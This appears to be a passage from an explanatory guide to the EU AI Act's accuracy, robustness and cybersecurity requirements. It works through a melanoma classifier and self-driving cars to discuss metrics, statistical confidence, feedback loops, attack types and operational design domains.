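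"As possible" can't mean regardless of other requirements either. Some methods for making a model more robust reduce its accuracy on ordinary images, although researchers disagree about whether this trade-off is inevitable. A provider that pursued only robustness could therefore breach the accuracy requirement in the same article. Nolte and colleagues note that Article 9 refers to an "appropriate balance" between measures and permits an acceptable residual risk.

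On the most sensible reading, the provider must adopt every measure that current methods make feasible, unless the measure would do more harm than good elsewhere. An assessor could then ask why the provider left out a known safeguard. The provider could not justify omitting a simple check that an image file is complete, but it could justify not making the classifier work with every camera in the world. The courts may have to settle the open question of whether expense alone is an excuse.

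### Systems and models

Robustness research mostly concerns models. In the classifier, the model is the trained part that turns an image into a label. The Act regulates the whole system, which also includes the focus check, the network connection and the screen where the doctor reads the label. Nolte and colleagues conclude that Article 15 requires providers to assess each component individually and use the results to determine the system's overall performance.

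Testing the components is necessary, but it doesn't show whether the whole system is robust. A model that misses 40% of melanomas in blurred photographs can still be part of a robust system if the focus check rejects nearly all blurred photographs. Conversely, components that work alone can fail together. After a dropped connection, for example, the software might display one patient's label beside another patient's photograph, and no test of the model would reveal it. Paragraph 4 applies to the system and its interactions, so the provider should also test the assembled product.

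*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) lists methods that suit this broader task, including stress tests with extreme loads or unusual cases, monitoring for changes in the data, and chaos engineering, in which testers deliberately cause faults in a setting that resembles real use.

The distinction also matters to a provider that buys its model from another company. Article 55 requires makers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the most capable class, to protect them against attack. Nolte and colleagues found no equivalent duty to make those models robust against noisy or shifting data. A company that builds a high-risk system on such a model therefore can't assume that its supplier was required to make it robust in this way.

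### Feedback loops

A feedback loop arises when a system's outputs influence its later inputs. Suppose the classifier kept learning from the clinic's records. Doctors send flagged lesions to a laboratory, but leave most unflagged lesions on the patient and record them as harmless. Of 1,000 lesions, the classifier leaves 740 unflagged, including 20 melanomas. If the doctors also miss those 20, the classifier trains on them as "harmless" and becomes more likely to miss similar melanomas.

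If a system continues to learn after sale, Article 15(4) requires the provider to eliminate the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible. The provider must also address any remaining loops with suitable measures. For a system that assesses lesions, the provider could, for instance, train only on lesions with a laboratory result or a long follow-up.

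A model that never changes can also be part of a feedback loop. Family doctors might notice which lesions the software flags and begin to refer only similar ones, and the clinic's patients would gradually stop resembling those in the test. Nolte and colleagues argue that the provider may still have to act under paragraph 1, because the loop can reduce accuracy. Their reading seems right, and the general duty in paragraph 4 supports it by covering inconsistencies that arise from interaction with people.

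The text is less clear about a company that collects clinic records and releases a retrained version every year. Its software doesn't learn between releases, but the 20 mislabelled melanomas still enter the training data. Treating this as continued learning would fit the purpose of the rule. Even if a court disagreed, Article 10 would still require training data to be as free of errors as possible.

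### Attacks

Schnitzer and colleagues split paragraph 5 into three obligations. The system must resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter its use, outputs or performance. The technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks, and they must include, "where appropriate", measures against weaknesses specific to AI. That qualifier applies only to these measures, so a provider can't use it to avoid the general duty to resist attacks.

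The Act names four main kinds of attack:

- In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with the training data so that the model learns something false.
- In model poisoning, an attacker tampers with a ready-made component that developers use in training.
- In model evasion, an attacker alters an input so that the finished model gets it wrong (such an input is an adversarial example).
- In a confidentiality attack, an attacker extracts information about the training data or the model itself.

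The list ends with "model flaws", a term with no established meaning in machine learning. Nolte and colleagues interpret it as flaws that let someone exploit an AI-specific weakness. This reading is reasonable because an ordinary programming error that no attacker can exploit belongs under paragraph 4.

They also propose testing whether a weakness is AI-specific by imagining the model replaced with hand-written rules. If the weakness disappears, it was specific to AI. A stolen administrator password would still be a problem, but a photograph with a few pixels altered to fool a neural network probably would not. The test works less well for some confidentiality attacks, because a competitor could reconstruct hand-written rules from the answers to many queries, just as it could copy a model. Providers have to guard against both kinds of weakness anyway, and Recital 76 mentions attacks through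 the underlying IT infrastructure as well as through data and models.

Unlike bad weather, an attacker searches for an input that makes the system fail. Suppose one in 10,000 small random changes to a photograph would make the classifier miss a particular melanoma. Ordinary camera noise makes one random change, so the risk of a miss is 0.01%. An attacker with a copy of the software can try 50,000 changes and keep one that works. The chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.9999^50,000, or about 99%. An attacker who can read the model's parameters may not need to guess, because the parameters help to calculate which change will work.

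A test for camera noise estimates the probability that a small random change to a photograph will make the classifier wrong. Security against an attacker depends on whether any permitted change can make it wrong. A system can do very well on the noise test and still be vulnerable to attack, so a good score in poor lighting is no evidence of security. Attackers also change their methods when they meet a defence. Nolte and colleagues conclude that the law can't require complex models to withstand every attack.

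The appropriate protection depends on who might attack the system and how. Tamponi and colleagues write that protection against adversarial attacks is crucial for self-driving cars but may not matter for an epidemiologist's forecasts of how a virus will spread. The melanoma company is less exposed to data poisoning if it trains on images from a few hospitals than if it accepts uploads from the public.

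Paragraph 5 mentions only technical solutions, whereas paragraph 4 requires "technical and organisational measures". Nolte and colleagues note that other EU laws on security, including the General Data Protection Regulation, require both. Requiring two employees to approve every change to the training data, for example, is an organisational measure and a simple defence against poisoning. The best reading is that a provider needs such measures whenever its system wouldn't be resilient without them, because paragraph 5 begins with a general requirement to be resilient.

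### Accident or attack?

Nolte and colleagues distinguish robustness, which protects against unintended causes, from cybersecurity, which protects against deliberate ones. Engineers, however, use "adversarial robustness" for resistance to deliberately altered inputs, which this distinction places under cybersecurity. A laboratory report on adversarial robustness therefore belongs with the company's evidence for paragraph 5.

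The drafting history supports their reading. The Commission's expert group placed resilience to attack under "technical robustness" in its 2019 ethics guidelines, and the Commission's 2020 White Paper largely did the same. The Commission first moved resilience to attack under cybersecurity in the 2021 draft of the Act. Recital 27 still uses the older wording, which Nolte and colleagues regard as a remnant.

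Paragraph 5 may not cover deliberate manipulation by a doctor with a valid login, who isn't obviously an "unauthorised third party". For example, a dermatologist at the clinic might edit a photograph so that the software flags a harmless mole and an insurer pays for its removal. The provider can treat this risk as reasonably foreseeable misuse under Article 9 without first deciding which paragraph of Article 15 applies.

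A more general objection is that the EU Cybersecurity Act of 2019 defines cybersecurity to include protection against accidents. It covers the activities needed to protect network and information systems, their users and others from cyber threats, which include any potential event that could damage those systems, intended or not. If an employee accidentally deletes the classifier's parameters, that is a cybersecurity problem under the 2019 law and a robustness problem under the AI Act. Nolte and colleagues warn of ambiguity because Article 42(2) of the AI Act lets a certificate under the 2019 law count towards compliance with Article 15.

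In practice the conflict is probably small. The certificate counts only for cybersecurity, and only as far as it covers the requirements of Article 15. If its scope also includes accidental deletion, the company has some extra evidence, but it still has to show that the classifier works in poor lighting and with incomplete images. The company can record the safeguards against deletion under both headings.

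### Credit under other cybersecurity laws

Besides certification under the Cybersecurity Act, the other way to reuse security work is through the Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, which sets security requirements for "products with digital elements", broadly hardware and software sold in the EU. A high-risk AI system within its scope counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 under three conditions. Prighter's *Chapter 1 (Art. 1 - 12)* page gives the first two: the product must meet the requirements in Part I of Annex I, and the manufacturer's processes must meet those in Part II. According to the testing company Nemko, Part I covers matters such as secure design and protection against known vulnerabilities, and Part II covers how manufacturers handle new vulnerabilities and security updates.

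The third condition is that the manufacturer's EU declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires. The European Commission's *Recital 77* page adds that the underlying risk assessment should consider AI-specific weaknesses such as data poisoning and adversarial attacks. Prompt server patching therefore shouldn't be enough if the manufacturer never considered whether someone could fool its model.

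The 2026 amendment repeated this rule in a new Article 42(3) of the AI Act. The European Parliament and Council explain that they wanted to make the link more visible without changing it. The rule does not cover accuracy or robustness. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the provider generally follows the AI Act's conformity assessment procedure for both laws to avoid duplicate checks.

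A company selling software that sorts job applications could use this route, but the maker of the melanoma classifier can't, because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes products covered by medical-device law, as Sorena's *EU Cyber Resilience Act FAQ* notes. The maker could still seek a certificate under the Cybersecurity Act if a suitable scheme covered its product, or show directly that the product meets paragraph 5.

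The relevant article of the Cyber Resilience Act applies from 11 December 2027, according to the law firm Hannes Snellman. That is nine days after Article 15 begins to apply to job-application software. European standards bodies published the first technical standard for the Cyber Resilience Act on 18 November 2026, and more than 30 others are in preparation, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. The first standard sets out generic principles for a wide range of digital products, and the Commission has requested separate standards on the cybersecurity of AI systems.

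## How is a level of accuracy chosen, measured and declared?

The maker of the melanoma classifier declares a sensitivity and specificity of 90% and promises at least 85% for each, but it could have reported quite different figures from the same test. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026), which also uses melanoma detection as its example, divides the provider's work into four choices: selecting metrics, balancing them, measuring them on suitable data and deciding what result is good enough. Each choice is partly technical, but it also affects which errors patients and doctors will face.

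Machine-learning research is of limited help with these choices because researchers mostly evaluate a model to see whether it beats other models on the same data. A clinic needs to know whether a model is good enough for its patients, and the best model in a comparison may still not be good enough.

### Selecting metrics

The classifier can be right or wrong in two ways each. It may flag a melanoma (a true positive, TP) or a harmless lesion (a false positive, FP). It may also leave a harmless lesion unflagged (a true negative, TN) or miss a melanoma (a false negative, FN). The usual metrics are ratios of these counts:

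- Sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN), the share of melanomas that the software flags. Engineers often call it recall.
- Specificity = TN / (TN + FP), the share of harmless lesions that it leaves unflagged.
- Positive predictive value = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged lesions that are melanomas. Engineers often call it precision.
- Statistical accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN), the share of all answers that are correct.

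Statistical accuracy is the easiest measure to understand and often the least useful. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues mention a skin-cancer app with a claimed accuracy of 99.8%. If 2 lesions in 1,000 are melanomas, a program that labels every lesion harmless is also 99.8% accurate, even though it misses every melanoma.

Statistical accuracy gives both kinds of error the same weight, as in the earlier warm-light test. But a false alarm may lead to an unnecessary examination or a small scar, while a missed melanoma may kill the patient. One way to reflect this difference is to count each missed melanoma as U false alarms and choose the software with the lowest total, U × FN + FP. Somebody then has to choose U, which is a value judgement.

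The company makes that judgement even if it never writes down a value for U. The classifier scores each lesion and flags those above a cut-off that the company chose. Suppose a lower cut-off would raise sensitivity from 90% to 95% and reduce specificity from 90% to 75%. Among the 1,000 test lesions, the software would find 10 more melanomas and flag 120 more harmless lesions. The change is worthwhile only if a missed melanoma is more than 12 times as bad as a false alarm. A company that keeps the higher cut-off has in effect decided that a missed melanoma is at most 12 times as bad.

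The company can't sell the software without a cut-off, so it has to trade deaths against a hospital's workload whether or not it puts a number on the trade-off. Some philosophers deny that anyone can weigh the two on a single scale, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues call the assumption behind U ethically controversial. If the company writes the number down, a dermatologist or a patients' group can at least object to it.

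Annex IV requires the provider to explain in the technical documentation why its metrics suit the system, but it doesn't prescribe particular metrics or a form for the explanation. An international report on testing AI-based systems, ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, also calls for a justification based on risk. Saying that sensitivity is standard in the field would be a weak justification. The company would do better to explain how many extra false alarms it would accept to find one more melanoma, and why.

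### Why a figure needs a population

A dermatologist who sees the label "likely melanoma" will want to know how likely that is. The answer is the positive predictive value, which depends on how common melanoma is among the lesions that the clinic examines. If π is the share of lesions that are melanomas, then

PPV = (sensitivity × π) / (sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)).

The table applies the declared sensitivity and specificity to the company's test population, where 20% of lesions are melanomas, and to a screening programme where 1% are.

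| Per 1,000 lesions | 20% melanoma | 1% melanoma |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas flagged | 180 of 200 | 9 of 10 |
| Harmless lesions flagged | 80 of 800 | 99 of 990 |
| Flagged lesions that are melanomas (PPV) | 180 of 260 (69%) | 9 of 108 (8%) |
| Unflagged lesions that are harmless | 720 of 740 (97%) | 891 of 892 (99.9%) |
| Correct answers overall | 90% | 90% |
| Correct answers if the software flagged nothing | 80% | 99% |

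About two in three alarms are correct in the specialist clinic, but only one in 12 is correct in the screening programme, although the software is the same and both declared percentages still hold. A doctor who took "90% sensitivity" to mean that 90% of alarms are correct would overestimate the share of correct alarms in both settings, and by much more in the screening programme.

The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same in the new population, and they may not. Family doctors refer lesions that look suspicious, so even the harmless ones in the company's test were fairly hard cases. A screening programme would include many plainly harmless moles, which could raise specificity, but it might also include smaller and earlier melanomas, which could lower sensitivity. A declared figure is therefore of little use unless the declaration also states the population it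 holds for.

The same caution applies to software that displays a probability. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* includes a check of calibration, which is how closely the confidence a system displays matches how often it is right. If the classifier showed "69% likely to be melanoma" beside every flagged lesion, it would be well calibrated in the specialist clinic, but the correct number in the screening programme would be 8%.

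### Balancing several metrics

A provider with several metrics may want to combine them into one score, which makes it easier to compare products or set a single pass mark. A common choice is the F-score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value. In terms of the counts,

F = (1 + β²)TP / ((1 + β²)TP + β²FN + FP),

where a larger β gives more weight to missed melanomas.

Suppose a rival product flags 138 of the 200 melanomas in the test and only 15 harmless lesions. With β = 1, both products have an F-score of 0.78, although the rival misses 62 melanomas and the company's software misses 20. With β = 2, the company's software scores 0.85 and the rival 0.72. Because the formula squares β, doubling β makes a missed melanoma count four times as much. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that an outsider who sees only the final score will struggle to work out which priorities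 it reflects.

Other combined metrics involve judgements too. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so a program that flags nothing scores only 50%, however rare melanoma is. But the average gives the two rates equal weight. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random melanoma gets a higher score than a random harmless lesion. It is useful for comparing models before a cut-off is chosen, but the clinic uses the software at one cut-off, and a model with a high AUROC can perform poorly there.

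A declaration is better with a separate figure for each metric. Annex IV explicitly requires separate accuracy figures for particular groups of people, but not for each metric. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest that the same reasoning applies to metrics as to groups, because an average can hide a serious weakness. The provider still has to decide how much each metric matters when it sets the minimums. The melanoma company promises at least 85% on both of its metrics. Among 1,000 lesions like those in its test, this allows up to 30 missed melanomas and 120 false alarms. A patient might well want a stricter limit on missed melanomas, even if it meant more false alarms.

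### Measuring on representative data

The declared sensitivity is an estimate from a sample. If a system gets a share r of n independent cases right, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the true rate is

r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r) / n).

For sensitivity, n is 200, because sensitivity is calculated only from the melanomas, and the interval is about 86% to 94%. For specificity, n is the 800 harmless lesions, and the interval is narrower, at about 88% to 92%. If the company repeated its test many times on fresh samples, about 95% of the intervals it calculated this way would contain the true rate.

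The company's promised minimum of 85% is therefore close to the limit of what its test supports. Stricter formulas put the lower end of the interval for sensitivity at almost exactly 85%. The promise also applies to "any clinic", whereas the interval is for the average across the clinics that supplied images. If half the clinics had a sensitivity of 96% and the other half 84%, the average would still be 90%. To support the promise, the company would have to compare results between clinics, which requires enough melanomas from each.

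Each patient group needs its own sample for the same reason. The test included only 12 melanomas on dark brown or black skin. Suppose the software flagged 11 of them, or 92%. An exact 95% interval runs from about 62% to nearly 100%, so the software might find almost every melanoma in these patients or miss more than a third. The 188 melanomas on lighter skin don't narrow the interval unless the company can show that skin colour makes no difference, which is what a separate figure for this group is meant to check.

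The number of cases needed grows quickly when a developer tests combinations of characteristics. To measure a sensitivity of about 90% to within 5 percentage points, the company needs about 138 melanomas. The same precision for every combination of three skin tones, two sexes and two cameras would require 12 groups of 138, or about 1,660 melanomas. Developers often use stratified sampling, which keeps the proportions of chosen characteristics the same in the training and test data. With small data sets, they can usually match each characteristic separately but not all the combinations. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that poor performance for a group such as Black women can then go unnoticed.

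A company that balances its test set by age and sex but not by skin tone may miss failures that mainly affect people with certain skin tones. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues recommend that providers document how they selected and stratified the test data and how they estimated uncertainty. The Act leaves many of these choices to the provider.

If some photographs of a patient are in the training data and others are in the test, the software may do well partly because it was trained on images of that patient's skin. The company should therefore keep all of a patient's photographs in either the training data or the test. Repeated photographs also make a test look larger than it is. If the 200 melanoma images came from 100 patients, two each, and the software was either right on both of a patient's images or wrong on both, the company would have only 100 independent cases, and the margin of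 error would be about 6 points instead of 4.

Many developers estimate the interval by bootstrapping instead of using a formula. The company would draw 1,000 lesions at random from its test set, returning each one before drawing the next, and calculate the sensitivity. After thousands of repetitions, the spread of the results shows how much the figure might vary by chance. The company can also draw whole patients instead of single lesions. But bootstrapping only reuses the lesions the company already has, so a narrow interval doesn't show how well the system works for patients who are missing from the test set.

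### When failures are rare

Some failures, such as the classifier displaying one patient's label beside another patient's photograph, are so serious that a provider has to show they almost never happen. If the true rate of such mix-ups is p, the probability of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n (the rule of three).

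If the company saw no mix-ups in its test of 1,000 lesions, the upper bound is 3 in 1,000. At that rate, a clinic that examines 10,000 lesions a year could still have 30 mix-ups. To support a rate of 1 in 10,000, the company needs about 30,000 trials without a mix-up. If one occurs, it needs about 47,000 trials in total for the same claim.

The 95% means that a system with a failure rate above the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of getting through the test without a failure, as *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains. It is easy to misread the figure as the probability that the system is safe.

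*Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), the classic statement of this limit, calculates how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. In 2013 the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, autonomous vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

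That is the easiest case, because it assumes that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock also considered a vehicle whose true death rate is 20% below the human rate. To have an 80% chance of demonstrating the improvement with 95% confidence, it would have to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take the same fleet about 500 years. For a 5% improvement, the distance rises to 215 billion miles. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so driving 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would be enough to show that a vehicle matches the human injury rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't demonstrate safety against deaths by test-driving alone before selling the vehicles. They recommended simulation, tests of selected scenarios and pilot projects, and rules that regulators would revise as evidence came in.

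### Ways around the limit

One response is to count evidence from before the road test. Zhao and colleagues let an assessor state a prior confidence θ that the vehicle meets an ambitious target ε, such as a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers. They then make the most pessimistic assumption that is compatible with this belief. If p is the human rate and nobody dies, the number of miles needed for 95% confidence is approximately

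n = ln(19(1 − θ) / θ) / (p − ε).

The requirement falls from 275 million miles to 69 million with a prior confidence of 90%, and rises to 476 million with a prior confidence of 10%.

The saving depends on having good grounds for the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that simple backup systems, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, could provide those grounds because engineers can verify such systems by conventional methods. The saving also disappears if people die. In an example with 43 deaths, the pessimistic method requires about 79 billion miles, against 5 billion with Kalra and Paddock's method. The pessimistic method therefore suits a product with a well-understood safety mechanism better than one whose safety depends mainly on a learned model.

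Testers can also focus on dangerous situations, such as a child stepping out from behind a parked van, instead of waiting for them to occur. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) reports that neither this approach nor counting miles is always better. To turn the share of scenarios a car fails into a failure rate on the road, testers must know how often each scenario occurs there. They also need a rule for when to stop testing.

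Simulation can supply many more miles, and some simulators generate traffic instead of replaying a fixed list of scenarios. *TeraSim* (2025) tested the planning software of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, in about 6,000 simulated episodes. It estimated about 4 crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly 2,000 times the rate of an average human driver. By the rule of three, about 1.6 million simulated miles without a crash would be enough to show a rate no higher than the human one. But the software received perfect information about surrounding objects and traffic lights, so the estimate excludes crashes caused by errors in recognising them. A simulator's crash rate applies to real roads only as far as the simulated traffic resembles real traffic.

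The detail in the data matters as well as the amount. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines records that show that software failed but not how. A monitor that can stop a car, for example, could fail by braking needlessly or by not braking before a collision. The paper finds that such records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. The melanoma company should therefore record missed melanomas and false alarms separately, because "ten errors in 1,000 lesions" could mean ten unnecessary examinations or ten untreated cancers.

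Finally, a company can collect the miles after release. The robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to its *Safety Impact* page. That is close to Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles, which seemed out of reach in 2016, but their figure assumes no deaths. Waymo accumulated these miles largely by carrying passengers, so the public bore some of the risk while it gathered the evidence. Salako and Muhammad describe a proposal by Bishop and colleagues to limit that risk by releasing vehicles in stages and expanding use only as safe operation justifies more confidence.

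### The assumption behind the numbers

The confidence intervals, the rule of three and Kalra and Paddock's mileages all assume that the test cases come from the conditions of use. Even 300,000 error-free results from camera A would therefore give no bound on the error rate for a third camera.

The calculations also assume that the cases are independent and that the system doesn't change. Both assumptions are usually simplifications. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that successive decisions by a car's software may be linked, so independence is at best an approximation. For example, a car that misjudges a cyclist is likely to misjudge the same cyclist a moment later.

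Zhao and colleagues calculated how much extra testing a change might require. Suppose a vehicle with a prior confidence of 90% has driven its 69 million miles without a death, and the company wants to use it in another city or install a new version of the software. If the assessor is certain that the change won't make the vehicle less safe, the old miles count in full. If the assessor is only 99% sure, the company needs about 19 million further miles without a death. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, more than the original test required. Modest doubt about whether the new conditions match the old ones can therefore remove most of the value of a very large test.

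### Who decides what is good enough?

Whether a system meets a sensitivity threshold depends partly on how the rule accounts for uncertainty in the measurement. Suppose the whole 95% interval must lie above a threshold of 85%. A company whose system catches 90 of 100 melanomas fails, because its interval starts at about 84%. A company whose system catches 360 of 400 has the same measured sensitivity, 90%, but passes because its interval starts at about 87%. This rule is sensible for high-risk systems because it rewards providers for testing more. Under a rule based only on the measured percentage, a company with a mediocre product could run a small test and pass by luck.

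The provider currently proposes the threshold. It knows the product best, but it also earns money if the product passes. A standards body could set a common minimum, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the planned harmonised standard on accuracy to deal mainly with procedure. European standards bodies usually avoid hard value judgements, and experts in many fields don't agree on acceptable error rates. A regulator has a better claim to decide, for example, how many missed cancers the public should accept. But it would struggle to set a figure for every use in Annex III, and a fixed figure could soon become outdated as the technology changes.

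Who should set the accuracy threshold probably depends on the task. Melanoma detection is a well-studied problem with a fairly clear correct answer, so a health regulator could reasonably set a minimum sensitivity for each role the software plays. People disagree about what counts as a correct answer when software sorts job applications, so the provider will have to propose a threshold and defend it. In either case, an outside assessor needs the provider's reasons for its metrics, weights and test data, because a threshold of 85% can be strict or lenient depending on those choices.

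Setting a threshold by comparison with human performance requires choosing which humans to compare with. For the melanoma classifier, they could be average dermatologists, the best dermatologists or family doctors. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the software's role. If it replaced dermatologists' yearly checks of high-risk patients, it should outperform dermatologists. If it only gave family doctors some extra help, a lower level might be enough. The company must also decide whether the software has to beat the doctors on both sensitivity and specificity, or only on one.

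A fair comparison between self-driving cars and human drivers has to account for differences in crash reporting. People leave about half of all crashes unreported, while companies must report even minor ones. When the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in four cities, it therefore reviewed 736 crashes of automated vehicles and judged that people would typically have reported only 22% of them to the police. On that basis, IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, but the overall figure was not a reliable guide for Austin, where the rate was 4% higher in a small sample.

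These results also apply only to certain kinds of journeys. The cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The company excludes motorways from its human benchmark and adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. None of its cities gets much snow.

Many people think the human benchmark is too low. Streetsblog USA (2026), in its report on the insurers' study, called the safety bar that human drivers set "way too low". The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and few passengers would accept a driver in that state. Sober, attentive drivers would be a stricter benchmark, but Waymo points out that nobody knows how many miles they drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. It is possible, however, to compare Waymo with drivers of newer cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability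 Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Injury claims were 92% lower than for all drivers and 90% lower than for drivers of the latest cars, so the stricter benchmark made little difference in that case.

Others object that the bar for machines is too high. Jonathan Adkins of the Governors Highway Safety Association complains in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect autonomous vehicles "to be flawless" while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, add that accepting a small risk at introduction may lead to larger safety gains later. This is a good argument for pilot projects if the technology improves with use. It is weaker for the melanoma classifier, because the classifier doesn't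 learn between releases and a patient whose cancer it misses this year won't benefit from a better version next year.

Being better than people on average is therefore useful evidence, but it shouldn't be the whole test. Waymo says its comparison isn't meant to establish what level of safety is reasonable, and it relies on a separate safety case for that decision. The melanoma classifier supports a dermatologist who examines every lesion, so the most informative comparison is between dermatologists working with and without the software. A classifier with the same sensitivity as the doctors could help them a great deal if it detects the melanomas they tend to miss, but if it misses the same ones, it may only make them more confident in their mistakes.

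## How are operating conditions described precisely enough to test?

No one can test a claim such as "works in poor lighting" until someone states how poor the lighting may be and how much worse the software may perform in it. Carmakers, aircraft regulators and medical device makers have each developed a way to write such statements, and each way has gaps that the others partly fill.

### A template for a robustness claim

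Tamponi and colleagues proposed that providers state "robustness of what" and "robustness to what". They derive both from the system's use case, data and model. The use case determines which errors matter most. A filter that selects videos for children should reject doubtful ones even if it also rejects some harmless ones, while a shop that wants to catch thieves may accept false alarms. The data determines what can go wrong with an input. A photograph may be noisy or out of focus, whereas a text may contain typing errors, substituted words or an unfamiliar style. The model matters because architectures have different weaknesses. For example, batch normalisation, a common training technique, can improve accuracy but makes some models easier to attack.

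Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies that used the same broad type of neural network to detect disease in medical images. Both measured AUROC before and after a disturbance, but the disturbances differed. In the first study, on kidney cancer, researchers attacked images of tissue with six methods, each at three strengths. In the second, researchers trained a model on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on X-rays from the United States. A hospital that read only "tested for robustness" wouldn't know that the X-ray study didn't test attacks.

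Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, likewise expect a robustness claim to name the system or component, the behaviour it must maintain, the conditions and the criterion for passing. With a statement of confidence added, these elements fit into a template with five parts:

- M, the metric
- C, the set of conditions in which the system should work
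- D, the set of disturbances, each with a maximum severity
- δ, the tolerated loss
- 1 − α, the confidence

The claim is then that, with confidence 1 − α,

M(C) − M(C, d) ≤ δ for every disturbance d in D,

where M(C) is the undisturbed performance and M(C, d) is the performance under disturbance d. The provider also has to declare M(C) itself, because even a poor classifier may lose nothing in bad light.

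For the melanoma classifier, M is sensitivity, C is the declared patients, clinics and cameras, and the confidence is 95%. Camera model and skin tone belong to C, but the company can treat a change in either as a disturbance. The limits in the table are invented.

| Factor | Range | How to compare | Tolerated loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of up to 2 pixels | Blur the same photographs with software | 3 points |
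| Lighting | Colour temperature from 4,000 to 6,500 kelvin | Photograph the same lesions under different lamps | 3 points |
| Camera model | A or B | Photograph the same lesions with both | 3 points |
| Skin tone | Four bands of measured skin colour | Compare different patients | 5 points |

Suppose the company blurs its 200 photographs of melanomas. The software now misses 4 that it flagged before and flags 1 that it missed before, so sensitivity falls by 1.5 points. If b is the number of new misses, c the number of new detections and n the number of melanomas, the standard error of the loss is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n, or about 1.1 points. The 95% upper bound on the loss is roughly 1.5 + 1.645 × 1.1, or 3.3 points, which exceeds the tolerated 3 points, so the test doesn't support the claim. With 400 melanomas and the same proportions, the bound would be about 2.8 points and the test would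 support the claim.

Skin tone is much harder to test, because the company can't photograph the same patient with a different skin tone. It has to compare two groups of patients, and chance affects the result in both. The company has 188 melanomas on lighter skin and 12 on dark skin. Even if the measured sensitivity were exactly 90% in each group, it would need about 200 melanomas on dark skin to show that the gap is at most 5 percentage points.

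### The operational design domain in driving

C is usually the hardest part of the template to write. Engineers of automated vehicles call it the operational design domain (ODD), a term from SAE J3016, the standard that grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. An ODD is the set of conditions in which a driving system is designed to function, including weather, location, time of day, and road and traffic features. A Level 4 car is designed to drive without a person taking over, but only within its ODD. A Level 5 car's ODD is unlimited, according to ISO 34503, *Specification for operational design domain*.

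The ISO standard arranges conditions in a hierarchy under three headings: scenery (fixed things such as roads and junctions), environmental conditions (such as wind, rain and fog) and dynamic elements (such as other road users). As *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) explains, the standard separates the ODD, where the vehicle is able to operate, from the target operational domain, where it will operate. For the melanoma classifier, the target domain is the patients and cameras of a particular clinic. The clinic can use the product safely if its target domain lies inside the declared ODD.

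An ODD can't list every condition, so its writer also has to decide how to treat the ones it leaves out. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) describes the two modes offered by ASAM OpenODD, a format that people and computers can both read. Anything the writer doesn't specify is outside the ODD in the restrictive mode and inside it in the permissive mode. The writer can choose a mode for the whole ODD or for single attributes. If an ODD doesn't mention hail, a car with a restrictive ODD must not drive in hail, while the maker of a car with a permissive one has in effect promised that it can. The permissive mode allows shorter documents, but it makes the maker responsible for conditions that it may never have thought of.

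A short restrictive ODD for an invented town shuttle might read as follows.

| Category | Limits |
|---|---|
| Scenery | 14 km of listed streets with a speed limit of up to 50 km/h and a gradient of up to 8%. No tunnels or level crossings. |
| Environment | Daylight. Rain of up to 5 mm per hour, averaged over five minutes. Visibility of at least 150 m. Road surface at 3 °C or warmer. |
| Dynamic elements | Shuttle speed of up to 30 km/h. Cars, cyclists and pedestrians may be present, but not trams. |
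| Anything else | Outside the ODD |

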